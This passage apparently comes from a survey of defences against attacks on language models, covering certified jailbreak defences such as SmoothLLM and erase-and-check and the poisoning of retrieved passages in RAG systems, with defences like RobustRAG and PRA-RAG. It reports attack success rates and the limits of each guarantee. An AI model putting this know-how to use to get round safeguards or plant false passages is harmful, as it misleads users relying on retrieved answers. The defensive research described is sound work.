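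Other certified defences have a similar weakness. SmoothLLM makes many copies of a prompt with randomly altered characters and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that changing a fixed number of characters in the attacker's suffix always breaks the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, write that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and they replace it with a probability estimated from measured attack success. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes more generally that such certificates are conditional. When an attack does not fit the assumption, a user gets only the underlying model's protection.

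In 2026 researchers still treated erase-and-check as a standard point of comparison, although many had turned to smoothing. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) lists it among the few defences with a guarantee. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies robustness to a limited number of changed tokens. Its bound uses the probability that a random selection of tokens includes a changed one, as in Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation. The certificate covers substitutions, which erase-and-check does not, but a full paraphrase changes too many tokens for either method.

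In that paper's tests, 12.4% of GCG attacks succeeded against erase-and-check, compared with 45.3% against a filter that rejects improbable text. TAP, a method that uses a language model to rewrite requests in ordinary language, succeeded against erase-and-check in 14.1% of attacks. The GCG figure does not contradict the certificate, since a filter can miss some requests even without a suffix.

### Answers from retrieved documents

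Many language-model systems search a collection of documents and answer from the passages they find. An attacker can plant a false passage without changing the model or the user's prompt. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered the passages given to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that checked factual claims. The attack fooled the system 35.7% of the time with one corrupted passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three, compared with 0.4% with none.

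A defender can limit each passage's influence the way Deep Partition Aggregation limits each training example's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes RobustRAG, which does this by processing the retrieved passages in isolation and then aggregating the results. In the simplest form, the model answers once from each passage and the most common answer wins. Suppose six of eight passages yield "Paris", one yields "Lyon" and one yields no answer. Corrupting two passages could at worst leave four answers of "Paris" and three of "Lyon", so "Paris" would still win, but corrupting a third could make "Lyon" win. The weakness is that no answer can combine facts from two documents.

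*PRA-RAG* (2026) addresses this by sampling small groups of the retrieved passages. By default it retrieves eight passages, samples groups of three, and merges the groups' numerical representations into one that resists outliers, which the language model uses to answer. If one of the eight passages is corrupt, 35 of the 56 possible groups contain only genuine text, but with two corrupt passages only 20 do. The paper's default attack corrupts 20% of the passages, rounded down, which is one in eight. An attacker who publishes several pages on the same subject could get more than one of them into the eight.
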